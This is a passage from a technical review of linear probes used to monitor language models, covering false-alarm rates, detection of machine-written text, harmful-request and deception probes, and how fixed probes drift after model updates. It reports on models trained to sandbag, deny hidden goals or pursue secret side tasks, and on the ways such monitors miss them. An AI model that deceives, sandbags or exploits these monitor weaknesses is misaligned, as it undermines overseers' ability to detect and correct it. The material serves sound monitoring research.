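It also matters what a false-positive rate counts. Zhang and colleagues set their thresholds on single turns, but the agents' runs averaged 16 turns. A monitor that checks every turn has many chances to raise a false alarm. With $n$ independent checks and a false-positive rate of $p$ for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is

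$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a probe has a 1% false alarm rate on each turn and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 15% of 16-turn conversations. False alarms tend to cluster in the same conversations, so the real figure would usually be lower, but still above 1%.

Unfamiliar data can make a threshold useless without changing the AUROC. If every score rises by the same amount on a new kind of text, their ranking stays the same, but many harmless inputs may cross the threshold. A developer therefore has to measure the false-positive rate on the kind of traffic the detector will process. An update to the underlying model can shift the scores similarly.

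### Detecting machine-generated text

A detector of machine-generated text regularly has to classify text on new subjects, in new languages and from new generators. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, tested how well linear probes work under such changes. They ran human and machine-written texts through a frozen Llama-3-8B model and saved the last token's activation at every layer. They used principal component analysis to reduce each activation from 4,096 numbers to 100.

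The researchers combined the layers in two ways. Their layer-averaged probe uses a separate logistic regression for each of the $L$ layers. It scales each weight vector $w^{(\ell)}$ to length 1 and averages the resulting scores:

$$s=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{w^{(\ell)}}{\lVert w^{(\ell)}\rVert}\cdot h^{(\ell)}$$

The concatenated probe joins the 100 numbers from each layer into one vector and fits a single logistic regression to it, so how much the probe relies on each layer is learned in training.

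The tests used four benchmarks, each with four subsets of 1,500 training texts and 500 test texts, half of them machine-written. When the training and test texts came from the same subset, the layer-averaged probe matched or beat the best of 16 existing detectors every time. Its largest lead was 18.9 AUROC points on a scale from 0 to 100.

To test the probes on unfamiliar data, the researchers trained them on one subset and tested them on another from the same benchmark. The comparison was with four of the strongest trained detectors. The table gives the gain over the best of these four, in AUROC points:

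| What changes between training and testing | Layer-averaged probe, mean gain | Range over four subsets | Concatenated probe, mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject or source | 5.3 | 0.4 to 7.5 | 4.4 |
| Language | 4.7 | 4.0 to 5.1 | 1.6 |
| Text generator | 2.4 | 1.5 to 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Writing task | 10.4 | 7.2 to 11.9 | 8.4 |

The paper's headline gain of 11 points is close to its best result. The average gain across all 16 subsets is 5.7 points for the layer-averaged probe and 4.0 for the concatenated probe, which did worse than an existing detector on news articles and on Chinese text.

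The comparison on unfamiliar data also leaves out eight detectors that the study classes as training-free. Since these detectors have no training subset, their scores can be fairly compared with the probe's on the same test subsets. Binoculars, which measures how surprising a text is to two language models, scored 93.1 on text from Cohere's model, and the layer-averaged probe scored 92.7. RAIDAR, which measures how much a language model changes a text when rewriting it, scored 91.5 on Chinese text, and the probe scored 87.0. The probe beat all eight on the other 14 subsets. Including the eight detectors lowers the probe's average gain from 5.7 points to 4.3.

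On one subset from each benchmark, the probes came close to their best AUROC with only 10 to 100 labelled examples. Quaremba and colleagues had computed the principal components from the full training set, but they found the same pattern without that step. They measured this on familiar data, so a probe for unfamiliar text may need more examples.

Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network lowered the AUROC on both familiar and unfamiliar text, and more nonlinear networks lowered it further. The researchers take this as evidence that a flat boundary separates human from machine-written text. Overfitting could also explain the result, because a neural network can represent a nearly flat boundary and does worse only if training leads it to a different one.

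The researchers suggest that the boundary is flat because machine-written texts occupy fewer directions in the activations than human ones do. That cannot be the whole explanation, because no flat boundary would separate two groups of activations with the same centre but different spreads. A more direct explanation for the probes' transfer is that probes trained on different subsets learned similar weight vectors, especially within the same benchmark.

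Token choice and text length also affected the results. Averaging over all tokens instead of using the last one lowered the layer-averaged probe's AUROC by 2 to 16 points on the four writing tasks. The drop was largest on texts where a machine had extended a human's paragraph. On scientific abstracts cut to 50 characters, the probe's AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.97 at 125 characters.

The main results are AUROCs, which do not show how many human texts the probe would wrongly flag at a strict threshold. Each test set contains about 250 human texts, so an estimate of a 1% false-positive rate would depend on two or three texts. A university would need a much larger test before using such a probe on students' essays.

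### Brief signals in long inputs

A harmful request can take up a tiny part of a long prompt. Kramár and colleagues built probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts about a million tokens. A standard linear probe averages the scores of all $n$ tokens:

$$f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j$$

Suppose a probe gives each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request a score of +5, and every other token a score of −1. In a 200-token prompt, the average score is (500 − 100)/200 = 2. If the same request comes with 9,900 tokens of ordinary code, the average is (500 − 9,900)/10,000 = −0.94, so a detector with a threshold of 0 misses it.

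One remedy is to score each token with the linear probe, keep a moving average, and use its highest value. With $s_j$ for the score of token $j$, the moving average is

$$m_j=\tfrac12 s_j+\tfrac12 m_{j-1}$$

The researchers also developed two nonlinear designs, which first pass each activation through a small neural network to get a vector $y_j$. Their *MultiMax* probe has several learned vectors $v_h$, called heads. It finds the highest-scoring token for each head and adds up the results:

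$$f=\sum_{h}\max_j\,(v_h\cdot y_j)$$

The *rolling attention* probe averages over every window of ten neighbouring tokens, using learned attention weights, and then takes the highest window average. For one head with vectors $q$ and $v$, the average for the window ending at token $t$ is

$$\bar v_t=\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\exp(q\cdot y_j)\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\exp(q\cdot y_j)}$$

The table shows error rates in percent, with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself as a prompted classifier for comparison. In a multi-turn attack, the harmful purpose becomes clear only over several turns.

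| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 75.4 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Attention, with long training inputs | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
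| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| Rolling attention | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 19.7 |

The mean-pooled linear probe caught most short attacks but almost no long ones. Taking the maximum over tokens solves that problem but causes more false alarms on long prompts, because they contain more harmless tokens that could score highly. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would cause a false alarm 59% of the time. A version of MultiMax with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Rolling attention reduces the risk of false alarms because it averages over neighbouring tokens before taking the maximum.

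These figures also depend on the thresholds, which Kramár and colleagues chose for each probe by minimising a weighted average of its error rates on validation data. The weights were 50 for the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, 5 for the rate of missed attacks, and 2 for the false-positive rate on harmless security questions. These weights suit a service where nearly all traffic is harmless. A company with different priorities would get different error rates from the same probes.

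The researchers conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to work across many kinds of input. Adding long inputs to the training set cut the attention probe's misses on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. Rolling attention, a better pooling rule, came close to that result after training on short inputs alone. It still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, perhaps because only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were of that kind.

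The linear probes in this study were probably weaker than they needed to be, because the training procedure had been tuned for larger probes. On public datasets with a Gemma model, the linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression from earlier work reached about 0.95. The comparison therefore somewhat exaggerates the new designs' advantage. Poor fitting is unlikely to explain the rise in missed attacks from 14% to 99%, because the same probe with the same threshold produced both figures.

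A probe can also classify only the inputs it scores very high or very low and pass the rest to a language model. When a probe passed about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted error was lower than with either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide. The combination used about a fiftieth of the computation needed to run Flash on every input.

### Detecting deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on contrasting pairs of honest and deceptive responses obtained by prompting. They reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. When they corrected it, the probes caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

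A near-perfect AUROC gives no warning of this problem, since it is the same whether the detector misses 4% of deceptive responses or 27%.

The probes also transferred poorly from prompted lies to lies learned in training. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it when asked. One of them deliberately did badly on maths questions in English. The models' written reasoning showed that they knew about the behaviour.

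On prompted lies, the median balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers) was 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained lies, it fell to chance level, about 0.5, for both the Goldowsky-Dill type of probe and a classifier that uses the probabilities of the model's answers. A new probe, trained on responses to follow-up questions such as whether the model had lied, scored 0.65.

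Training data can teach a probe to detect something that merely accompanies deception. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had language models play characters such as a flat-earther, then tested eight linear probes from earlier work. In the basic test, true answers followed a normal prompt and false ones followed a prompt to play the character, so a probe could succeed just by telling the prompts apart. To rule this out, another version placed both kinds of answer after the character prompt. Many probes failed to tell true answers from false ones, particularly in this version.

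The researchers also built three tests in which truth conflicts with another property. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones. A probe that detects obedience instead of truth will rate the wrong answer as more truthful. In the other two, the false answer is the more probable one or matches a character's beliefs. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. A new linear probe passed all three after training on simple facts, including answers that conflicted with the instructions.

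More varied training data can correct some of these failures:

- Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, added a range of writing styles to the training data for two Gemma 3 models. The probes then reached mean AUROCs of 0.979 and 0.983 on styles they had not seen.
- Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single general probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is a ceiling, because the researchers made that choice after seeing the results.
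- Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Their probes were still improving at about 153,000 training examples, whereas the machine-text probes needed fewer than 100.

Hollinsworth and colleagues used their probes to monitor AI agents that had secret side tasks. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and supplied the answer, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The difference between the probe's scores for the two answers was the score for the action:

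$$s=\text{score}(\text{Yes})-\text{score}(\text{No})$$

Subtraction cancels anything in the conversation that raises or lowers both scores equally, which helps when the probe meets unfamiliar text.

On one set of tests, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model that monitored only the agent's visible actions. Detectors with similar AUROCs can differ more at a fixed false-positive rate. On the largest Qwen model, at a 1% false-positive rate, one probe's detection rate for steps after an agent had started its side task was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a leading language-model monitor. However, the researchers set these thresholds on the test data, so the false-positive rates could be higher in use.

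Their strongest probes were nonlinear and used many tokens and layers at once. An average of linear probes from several layers came within 0.05 AUROC of them on most of the larger models. The gap was wider on Kimi K3, where the linear probes scored 0.89 and the best nonlinear ones scored 0.98.

### What the detector reads

A probe on a model's activations may rely on evidence that anyone could find by reading the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tested this for three behaviours: deliberate underperformance (sandbagging), flattery and bias. In the original tests, text such as a system prompt or the model's written reasoning could reveal the behaviour. Filtering out this text lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points.

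The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, AUROC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging, it was 0.51, compared with 0.89. The sandbagging probe therefore did no better than chance without textual evidence.

A probe may score low on such models because it failed to find an internal signal or because there was no signal to find. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of earlier models with trained-in deceptive behaviour and found little evidence that most of them internally represented what they were concealing. A model can learn to deny a behaviour without representing the denial as false.

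Hollinsworth and colleagues provide evidence that probes can sometimes detect lies that can't be detected from the text alone. They compared two fine-tuned models that each denied having a particular goal, where the denial was true for only one of them. A classifier given only the text could do no better than chance, but a nonlinear probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies at a false-positive rate of 3%.

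Two models with different weights may also have different activations for reasons unrelated to lying. Another test avoids that problem by comparing a single model's denials of a goal it has with its denials of goals it lacks. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight models and 0.63 on the weakest. The denials name different goals, so this test doesn't rule out every textual cue. Together, though, the two tests make it unlikely that text or differences between models account for all of the probe's success.

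These results are consistent with the finding that linear probes often depend on text, because Hollinsworth and colleagues used a more flexible probe, far more varied training data and different behaviours. Their results show that a probe can find an internal signal, but not that a typical linear probe does.

Whether a probe's reliance on text is a problem depends on what the detector is for. A request for help with a cyberattack is harmful because of its content, so a probe for such requests should respond to the text. Even if a text-only classifier does equally well, the probe may be the better choice because the model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier.

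The probe can still rely on the wrong textual cues. A student asking how a famous data breach happened may use the same words as an attacker. The rolling attention probe flagged 6.7% of short, harmless security questions but 0.7% of short, ordinary prompts. To reduce such errors, developers need to train and test the probe on harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones.

A probe's reliance on text is a much more serious problem when the probe is supposed to detect something that isn't evident from the text. A probe that identifies sandbagging by detecting an instruction to sandbag will miss a model that sandbags without being told to. Developers should compare the probe with a text-only classifier and test it on cases where the text contains no sign of the behavior.

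The choice of model to probe can also limit what the probe can detect. Zhang and colleagues tested their probe on transcripts from Gemini agents but took the activations from GLM-4.7-Flash. Those activations could reflect how GLM processed the transcript, but they contained no information about the agent's internal state beyond what was in the text. A probe trained on them can check an agent's claims against its tool results, but it cannot determine whether the agent internally represented a claim as false.

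### Comparing probes with output confidence

A model's output probabilities provide another signal that needs no access to its activations. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, compared this signal with linear probes for detecting hallucinations. In their main test, a hallucination was a wrong answer to one of 500 trivia questions. They measured confidence as the product of the probabilities the model gave to its answer's tokens, adjusted for length. They trained probes on activations from just before the answer and from its first few tokens.

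| Model | Parameters | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 | +0.032 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 | +0.008 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 | −0.043 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 | −0.023 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 | −0.025 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 | −0.101 |
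| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 | −0.081 |

Confidence did better than the probe in the five larger models and slightly worse in the two smallest. The table uses the best token position and layer for each model, which favors the probes, but they might have done better with more than the few hundred training examples they had. The models are small and old by current standards, so the result may not hold for today's largest ones.

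In deception detection, too, a signal from the output can do as well as a probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked their eight models with hidden goals whether they had answered truthfully, and compared the probabilities of the possible replies. This gave a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the nonlinear probe. A detector that needs access to activations should therefore have to beat both the model's output probabilities and a text-only classifier.

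Unlike output confidence, a probe can raise an alarm before the model has written anything. In Roy and colleagues' experiment, the AUROC just before the first token was 0.663 for Pythia-1.4B and 0.630 for Qwen2.5-7B. It was lower in both models by the fifth position tested, but neither difference is statistically significant after correction for testing seven models. An AUROC of 0.63 is too low for blocking answers, but a probe at that level could still help a system decide which questions to look up before answering, where a false alarm would only lead to an unnecessary search.

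## Fixed probes when the underlying model is updated

Companies regularly replace the models behind their products, but a probe's weights are fitted to the activations of the model it was trained on. After an update, a developer can keep the old probe (a *fixed probe*) or retrain it on the new model's activations (a *refitted probe*). A fixed probe needs no new labels, but it may rank inputs less accurately than before, or flag far more or far fewer of them.

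### What an update can do to the scores

If an update moves an activation from $h$ to $h+d$, a linear probe's score $w\cdot h+b$ changes by $w\cdot d$. A small movement along $w$ can therefore push many inputs over the threshold, even though a much larger movement at right angles to $w$ would leave the score unchanged.

Suppose a probe's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 for benign inputs and mean 3 for harmful ones, both with standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of the benign inputs. The table shows how this detector performs if an update changes the scores but the threshold stays the same.

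| Change in the scores | Benign inputs flagged | Harmful inputs flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Every score rises by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |
| Every score falls by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |
| Every score is 1.5 times as large | 6.0% | 93% | 0.983 |
| Harmful inputs' mean falls from 3 to 2 | 1.0% | 37% | 0.921 |

When every score rises by 1, 9.2% of benign inputs are above the threshold, because their old scores were above 1.326. The AUROC does not change, because the inputs stay in the same order.

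A new threshold undoes the changes in the middle three rows, but not the change in the last row, where the two groups have moved closer together along $w$. They may have done so because the direction that separates them has rotated away from $w$, or because the information has become harder to decode. Refitting the probe helps distinguish these causes. If the refitted probe scores 0.983 again, the information is still linearly decodable and the old weights were out of date. If it also scores 0.921, a linear probe can no longer separate the groups as well as before.

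### False-positive rates after public updates

The false-positive rate often changes substantially after real updates, even when the AUROC barely changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts on open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then applied the same probe and threshold to the model's successor. They tested 16 public updates, two of them on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 tests.

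The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by at least half in one. No AUROC changed by more than 0.0058. These are six of the tests:

| Update | False-positive rate, as a multiple of the old rate | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruction-tuned | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
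| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruction-tuned | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, one later training stage to the next | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The first row shows the largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The multiple in the table is the average ratio over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts, so it is not exactly 15.12 divided by 1.01.) The last row is close to the invented example in which every score falls by 1. This detector misses most harmful prompts after the update, but its AUROC barely changes.

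It is less clear which kinds of update do the most damage. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests in the first group of updates, which mostly turned base models into instruction-tuned ones. In the second group, which mostly updated models that were already instruction-tuned, it at least doubled in only two of nine. But the groups also differed in how the researchers formatted the prompts and averaged the activations, and in both of those two tests the formatting changed along with the model. The single large fall is too little evidence to tell how often updates make a detector too permissive.

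A controlled experiment gives some evidence that the training data affects a fixed probe's false-positive rate. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on different datasets for 25 steps. The false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target after training on general instructions and 21 times its target after training on a safety dataset. The researchers suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the harmful side of the probe, though they trained only one model on each dataset.

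A looser threshold doesn't remove the problem. With a 5% target, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in five of the 18 tests instead of ten. The multiple is usually smaller because benign scores are already more common near a looser threshold. In the invented example, raising every score by 1 increases a 1% rate to 9.2% and a 5% rate to about 26%, which is a smaller multiple but adds more false alarms.

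### Rechecking and resetting the threshold

The developer needs to check a detector's threshold after every update to the model, but can do so without new labels. They can run the benign prompts used to set the original threshold through the new model and count how many the old probe now flags.

Shire and Kim also tested a check that estimates the rate from all of the scores instead of counting the few above the threshold. Let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores before the update, $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ the same quantities afterwards, and $T$ the threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve, the false-positive rate changes by a factor of

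$$G=\frac{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. For a rise of 1 in every score, $G$ is about 9.2. The check raises an alarm if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

The researchers compared the checks on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first group:

| Check | Large changes detected | Other cases correctly cleared |
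|---|---|---|
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count on the stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| AUROC falls by 0.05 or ends below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |

The direct count does about as well as the estimate and requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, but it is noisy. With 1,000 stored prompts and a true rate of 1%, the count will usually fall between 4 and 16, so a developer who needs to detect small changes has to store more prompts.

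Changes in the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores account for most of the changes in the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim shifted and rescaled the old benign scores to match the new mean and standard deviation, then compared the resulting false-positive rate with the actual one. In the second group of updates, the two rates agreed within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 combinations of update and layer, compared with 73.0% when only the mean was matched. Agreement was weaker in the 22 combinations where the false-positive rate had changed noticeably, falling to 77% with both adjustments and 41% with the mean alone.

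If the false-positive rate has changed, the developer can set a new threshold using the new scores for the same prompts. In the first group of tests, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The stored prompts must resemble the detector's traffic, or the new threshold may miss the target rate on that traffic.

Resetting the threshold does not restore the old detection rate. In the Mistral test with the largest rise, the probe flagged 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 79% after it, but only 35% once the researchers had reset the threshold. The apparent improvement came entirely from the probe flagging more prompts of every kind, benign ones included. The developer can't measure how many harmful prompts a detector misses from benign prompts alone, so they should also keep a labelled set of harmful prompts and run it through each new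 model.

### When the ranking gets worse too

The AUROC also falls after some updates. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested fixed probes for harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations and prompts that a model should refuse. The study covers 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and training sample, using a small Gemma model and Qwen2.5-7B.

Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's weights, caused a fall of that size in 43% of cases, and LoRA on a quantized model did so in 54%. Across all updates, 57% of the tests on personal-data probes showed such a fall, compared with 8% for the refusal probes.

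In 42 cases that Duan examined further, refitted probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC, so most of the information that the old probes missed was still linearly decodable. Duan also repaired probes without labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. Duan then applied the old probe to the mapped activations. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70.

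That is a lenient standard for a detector because it doesn't involve the threshold. When Shire and Kim tried this kind of repair with a general linear map, the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests. With a map that could only rotate or reflect the activations, it was off by that much in 13 of 27. A developer who realigns a probe still has to check its threshold.

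### Large rotations with little loss

A fixed probe can also keep its ranking when the model has changed substantially. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The training prompts came from XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to the base model's instruction-tuned version and to a *distilled* version, fine-tuned on reasoning generated by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1.

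The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from another source.

For example, suppose activations have two dimensions with equal spread in each, the groups' means differ by (3, 0), and the probe reads only the first dimension. After an update, the means differ by (3, 2). The separating direction has rotated by 34°, but the difference along the first dimension is still 3, so the fixed probe's AUROC remains 0.983. A refitted probe could use both dimensions and reach 0.995.

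Tsatsos's results fit this pattern. In all eight comparisons, a probe trained on the successor did better than the original probe had done on the base model. In theory, if the data form two round clouds of equal size, a rotation of $\theta$ leaves the fixed probe with $\cos\theta$ of the separation that the successor's own probe achieves. That would be 82% to 86% for the distilled models, but the fixed probes kept 88% to 98%, perhaps because part of the rotation was at right angles to their weights. This explanation is tentative because there were only four distilled models, all made with one developer's method.

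The threshold was less stable than the ranking here too. Of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the probes flagged 29% to 42% on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Tsatsos did not tune the threshold, so these figures use the logistic regression's default of 0.5.

### Comparing checkpoints with refitted probes

Researchers also use probes to track what a model represents as training continues, by comparing saved versions called *checkpoints*. A fixed probe can make it look as though the model has lost more information than it has.

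Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, studied whether a model keeps track of facts in its prompt. Each prompt paired several names with tasks, added distracting words and then asked for the task paired with one of the names. They used a linear probe on the last token of the question to identify the correct task. They followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model through reinforcement learning on coding problems, which rewards successful code.

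The fixed probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. The fixed probe's loss therefore has two parts:

$$\underbrace{0.864-0.714}_{0.150}=\underbrace{(0.864-0.792)}_{0.072}+\underbrace{(0.792-0.714)}_{0.078}$$

Refitting the probe recovers slightly more than half of the loss, 0.078, so that part reflects outdated probe weights. The other 0.072 is a drop in what this kind of probe can decode from the available training examples. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the two parts do not measure rotation and loss of information, respectively. For example, the model might have moved some of the information into a nonlinear form. They also report that a refitted probe showed no clear trend across the same series of checkpoints, so even the 0.072 is uncertain.

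The error from using a fixed probe can be much larger. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. A linear map plus a shift, fitted without labels, restored their performance in all nine cases, while rotation alone corrected only about half of the drift. A researcher with only the fixed probes would have concluded that the information had vanished.

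A diagnostic comparison across checkpoints needs a probe refitted at each one, with the same labelled data and the same search over layers and penalties. Merchant and colleagues, for example, trained new edge probes on each fine-tuned BERT. Similarly, if a developer moves to a new pretrained model, the frozen-probe baseline for measuring a fine-tuning gain has to come from a probe trained on that model.

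### Why the results differ

The four studies of fixed probes measured different things after different kinds of training:

| Study | Update | Activations the probe reads | Result for the fixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shire and Kim | New releases and later training stages | Average over the prompt | AUROC changes by at most 0.0058, but the false-positive rate often doubles |
| Tsatsos | Distillation and instruction tuning | Average of the prompt's last eight tokens | AUROC changes by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest |
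| Duan | Fine-tuning with LoRA | Last token of the formatted prompt | AUROC often falls by 0.05 or more |
| Ravulapalli and Chadha | Reinforcement learning on code | Last token of the question | Accuracy falls from 0.864 to 0.714 |

The choice of measure explains part of the difference. AUROC does not change when a shift affects all inputs equally, so the first two results are compatible with large changes in the false-positive rate. Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe chose among 25 tasks by comparing their scores. A shift that raises one task's score more than another's can change the answer, even if the activations still separate the tasks well.

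The choice of token may matter as much. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their later versions on distinguishing human-written from AI-written German texts. Fixed probes on the text itself lost an average of at most 0.15 standard deviations of separation between the groups at any depth. At the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, they lost an average of 0.7 to 1.9 standard deviations in the upper third of the layers. Many of the text probes had perfect scores, which could hide small changes, but the loss was also small on short chat messages, where the scores were lower.

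The two studies in the table with the largest losses both used the last token. In Shire and Kim's data on one OLMo update, AUROC also fell by up to 0.048 when the probe read the last position, but it rose by 0.003 when the probe averaged over the prompt. However, they also chose a new layer and penalty for the second version. None of these studies varied the token position and the type of training separately, so the size of each effect is unknown.

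In four of the six model families, Laubrock's refitted probes at the last position also decoded authorship less well after the later training, on at least one set of texts. A checkpoint comparison could therefore correctly show a loss at the answer position and almost none in the text.

### Making a probe portable

An updated model usually starts from its predecessor's weights, so many of its activations still line up with the old ones. Models trained independently lack this connection. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B perform at chance, even though the two models have the same number of layers and activations of the same length.

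*Relative representations* get around this by describing each input through its similarity to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) introduced the idea with cosine similarity. Bakker and Louizos use angles instead. With $h(x)$ for the activation of input $x$ and $a_1,\dots,a_k$ for the anchors, the new representation is

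$$r(x)=\big[s(h(x),h(a_1)),\ \dots,\ s(h(x),h(a_k))\big],\qquad s(u,v)=\arccos\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Suppose an input has the activation (1, 0) and two anchors have (1, 1) and (0, 1). The input's relative representation is its angles to the two anchors, (45°, 90°). If another model rotates all three activations by the same amount, the angles stay the same, and so does the probe's score. The angles also stay the same if every activation doubles in length. But a shift changes them. Adding 1 to the first number of each activation gives (27°, 45°).

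Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all of a model's layers before measuring the angles, so there is no need to match layers between models. They used 300 or 600 anchors. To move a probe to a new model, a developer runs the anchors through it once and applies the old weights to the new angles, with no labels from the new model. The table gives AUROC on a scale from 0 to 100. For the last column, Bakker and Louizos chose which model's probe to transfer by testing the candidates on other models.

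| What the probe predicts | Ordinary probe, same model | Relative probe, same model | Relative probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, general knowledge (MMLU) | 94.8 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Correct answer, common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 89.4 | 89.1 | 73.1 |
| Unsafe reply (BeaverTails) | 96.5 | 94.9 | 86.4 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 77.9 | 81.8 | 78.0 |

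The relative representation keeps nearly all the information a probe needs on its own model, and most of it remains usable after the probe is transferred. Averaged within each type of task, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the relative probes' AUROC above chance. They also degraded less than ordinary probes when two Qwen models were fine-tuned with LoRA.

The method can fail without warning, though. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a transferred probe for correct maths solutions scored 52.4, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on that model's own activations reached 78.5, so the activations contained information that the transferred probe missed. Transfer also reduced performance more at a fixed false-positive rate of 10% than the AUROCs suggest. A developer who moves a relative probe to a new model therefore still has to set its threshold on benign inputs, and needs some labelled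 examples to check whether it works.

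## Choosing between a frozen probe and a fine-tuned classifier

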